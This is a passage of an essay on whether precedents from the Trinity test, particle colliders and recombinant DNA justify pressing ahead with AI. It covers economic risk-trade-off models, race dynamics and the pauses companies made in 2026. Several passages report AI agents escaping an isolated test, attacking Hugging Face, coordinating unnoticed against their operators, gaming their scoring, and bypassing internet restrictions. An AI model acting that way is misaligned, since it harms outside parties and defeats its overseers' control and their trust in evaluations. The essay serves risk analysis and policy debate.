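
A few famous false alarms provide little evidence about an unrelated danger. This weakens the simplest argument for going ahead with AI, which is that earlier fears of this kind proved groundless.

No accelerator ever produced a small, harmless strangelet that might have been a sign of a dangerous one, whereas AI systems have also already escaped their operators' control in a limited way. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored and to game it.

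That is very far from killing everyone, and people found out and stopped it. But it shows that agents can act together against their operators' wishes without the operators noticing at first, which is part of what people mean by loss of control.

### Growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

A better argument for going ahead with AI is that a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. Richard Posner guessed that the Brookhaven collider's research was worth $250 million a year. If AI greatly speeds up growth or cures major diseases, its benefits would be many thousands of times larger.

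The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) examines this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma*, asking under what conditions people should continue rapid progress in AI and when they should stop. In one version, he supposes that AI brings very fast growth and a 1% chance each year of ending the world. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that in this version people with "log" preferences would accept a one in three chance of killing everyone in return for consuming 50 times as much. Log preferences mean that each doubling of people's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing.

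A stripped-down version of the problem reproduces these figures. Suppose consumption grows at a rate *g* of 10% a year while people use AI, and that each year of use carries a chance *δ* of extinction. After *T* years they stop, and the survivors keep the standard of living they have reached. Set today's consumption at 1 and let the value of a year of life at consumption *c* be 6 + ln *c*. (The 6 means that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption.) The expected value of each later year is then

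e^(−*δT*) × (6 + *gT*).

The first factor is the chance of surviving and the second is how good life is for survivors. The product is largest when

*T* = 1/*δ* − 6/*g* = 100 − 60 = 40 years.

By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

The answer is very different if extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. In the table, "fast" means that the formula is 7 − 1/*c* instead of 6 + ln *c*. Life today is still worth 6, but no amount of wealth can raise its value above 7.

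| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Annual risk | Years of use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (log) | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Slowly (log) | 2% | none | same as today's | 0 |
| Fast | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| Fast | 0.1% | 27 | 14 times today's | 2.6% |

With either curve, people should use AI at all only if the annual risk is below *g*/6, which is about 1.7% for growth of 10% and 0.5% for growth of 3%. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects fairly modest productivity gains in the near term.

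Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over a decade works out to just over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That passes the test if AI brings 10% growth, but not 3%. Williams's reported estimate of 70% over three years is about 33% a year, which fails at any plausible growth rate.

Longer lives can matter more than wealth. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), explosive growth outweighs the risk in Jones's model only if people have nearly log preferences or expect large gains in life expectancy. For example, people who each have a 1% chance of dying every year can expect to live another 100 years. If AI halved that chance, they could expect another 200 years, so they could accept a one-off gamble with a 50% chance of killing everyone and still have the same life expectancy as before.

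This sum counts extinction only as the deaths of people alive now, leaving out the people who would have been born later, whom Kent wanted to count. It also obscures the conflicting interests of the living, because the gamble offers most to someone who is old or ill and could offer very little to a healthy child. People who object to the terms cannot opt out of the gamble.

Economists do not generally read these models as a reason to rush. Jones later estimated that reducing catastrophic risk from AI would justify spending at least 1% of GDP every year. Acemoglu and Lensman found that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its adopters do not bear all of them.

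This reasoning does not rely on history. If Jones's assumptions are right, they can justify a risk that nobody has taken before. The colliders' safe operation does not support those assumptions, because the physicists never claimed that their discoveries were worth a real chance of extinction.

### Rivals who will go ahead anyway

Suppose a company thinks its own AI system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20% chance. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 90% chance the rival will build one instead. The risk of catastrophe would be 18% (0.9 × 20%) if the company stopped and 10% if it went ahead, so on these numbers it ought to continue.

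The rival can make the same calculation with the names swapped. Each may sincerely believe it is the more careful, and they can't both be right. Competition may also make both careless. If racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 25% whoever wins, they have made the world more dangerous than if either had let the other go first.

The history gives this argument limited support. The fear of a German bomb was a real reason to begin the Manhattan Project, but it had disappeared by the time of the test. Biologists also had rivals in 1974, yet scientists around the world observed a voluntary moratorium. That was much easier than stopping AI would be, because the biologists gave up only some months of research and had few investors. Still, it shows that competitors sometimes cooperate. Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and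 that they could stop on their own.

### Why the earlier reasons for confidence do not carry over

The main reason for thinking Trinity safe was the heat-balance argument for the atmosphere. Nobody has a comparable theory that sets a limit on what an AI more capable than its makers would do, or on how well they could control it.

However, no established theory predicts that such an AI would kill everyone either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* stresses that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need a further way to reach every survivor. Sceptics can reasonably ask those who predict extinction to describe how that would happen.

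In the physics cases, critics could say quite precisely how the disaster would happen, which helped the defenders. For example, a strangelet had to be stable and negatively charged to be dangerous, so physicists could examine each condition. The feared routes from AI to extinction are vaguer, which makes them less convincing but also harder to rule out.

AI also has no natural record like the one that cosmic rays provided for the colliders, because artificial superintelligence does not occur in nature. As a partial substitute, Harford suggests forecasting smaller disasters and seeing how many occur. Some may well occur. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

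A record like that would show whose forecasts to trust, but it might be little help in estimating the risk of extinction. Researchers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact partly because small and large asteroids obey the same laws. An accident with today's AI may have quite different causes from a loss of control over a much more capable system.

Physicists broadly agreed that the colliders were safe, whatever they thought of particular arguments, but researchers disagree widely about whether AI is safe. Nielsen, who finds the danger from AI plausible, says that people's intuitions about such risks depend heavily on their training and that a few examples rarely change them.

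Expert disagreement about AI would matter under the German Constitutional Court's standard for the LHC, although disagreement is not itself evidence of danger. The standard requires that experts be able to rule out any intelligible route to an apocalyptic disaster. Scientists overwhelmingly rejected the fears about the LHC, whereas a complaint about AI could cite Hinton and hundreds of survey respondents. The complaint might still fail, because the complainant would have to explain in detail how AI could lead to such a disaster.

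### Who profits and who has agreed

The companies that decide whether to train and release AI systems expect to make a great deal of money from them, which is a stronger conflict of interest than any physicist had at CERN. But a company may also gain attention and investment by describing its product as powerful enough to end the world, so the conflict does not always favour reassurance. In one of Palisade's interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her.

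Some people who give high estimates of the risk keep working on AI. Nanda calls his estimate of at least 10% absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. That may be a good reason for an individual safety researcher to stay, but it is a weaker reason for a company to continue, since the company helps create the danger its researchers are trying to reduce.

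This is the sharpest break with the earlier cases, because there is no known precedent for people putting the chance of extinction at one in ten and carrying on. Bethe, the Brookhaven panel and CERN's reviewers all went ahead, or advised others to, because they thought the disaster would not happen. Even Compton, on the least flattering account of him, accepted only a few chances in a million.

The public has not clearly accepted the risk either. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. The poll covers only one country and was taken just after the warnings from Anthropic's staff had dominated the news, but it does not support the claim that society has already consented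 to the risk.

### A danger that arrives in steps

The Trinity test and the collider experiments each started at a definite moment, but companies build AI as a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can test one before training the next. This is closer to recombinant DNA research, where biologists began with weak organisms and changed the rules as they learned. It also resembles the gradual start that Plaga wanted at CERN.

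In principle, this makes AI much better suited to a cautious approach than Trinity was. Nobody could have tested ignition on a small part of the atmosphere first, but people did learn from the attack on Hugging Face.

The drawback is that nobody has to decide about the whole risk. Twenty new models that each carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe would together carry about 9.5%, but a manager could call the added risk small each time. Brookhaven's director had to commission a safety review because the machine had a start date. Superintelligence may have no such date, and people might recognise the dangerous step only after taking it.

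Building in steps also helps only if early failures are visible and people respond to them. Forecasters on the expert panel disagreed about this. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Tests could also become less informative if agents work out how they are being scored, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

### The pauses of 2026

Two AI companies showed in 2026 that they can pause some of their training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

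In September OpenAI went further and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced this to an agent that had bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

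These decisions count against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But in the biologists' moratorium, Berg and his colleagues asked everyone to stop before any accident had happened. The AI companies mostly stopped after incidents, one company at a time, and each chose when to resume. As far as these reports show, none of them said what chance of catastrophe it would tolerate. Kent's complaint about Brookhaven, that the acceptable risk depended on whomever the laboratory consulted, applies even more strongly here.

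Competition can lead AI companies to abandon safety promises they made in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026).

In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. At the end of the month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

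The US government can act more forcefully. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two models Anthropic had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The Cambridge council had that kind of power over P3 laboratories in 1976.

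### What follows on each set of assumptions

Someone who agrees with LeCun that the danger is negligible does not need a precedent for accepting risk. But by the standard of the past cases, they do need an argument that is as specific as the one about nitrogen and that outsiders can check. Until they provide one, the fear of AI cannot be described as "investigated and dismissed".

If someone believes the chance of extinction from AI is 10% or more, every case counts against going ahead. They may still support building AI because of its benefits, or because a more reckless rival would otherwise build it first. But the first reason depends on how much extra wealth and longer life are worth, and the second depends on whether the rival really is more reckless, which each company will be tempted to judge in its own favour.

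Hinton doubts that anyone can give a sensible estimate. The biologists at Asilomar could not state a probability either, and they relied on graded, provisional precautions. That approach can work for AI as long as people can detect a failure and recover from it. A system that they could not switch off or correct is more like mirror bacteria, which scientists at the 2025 meeting largely agreed nobody should make.
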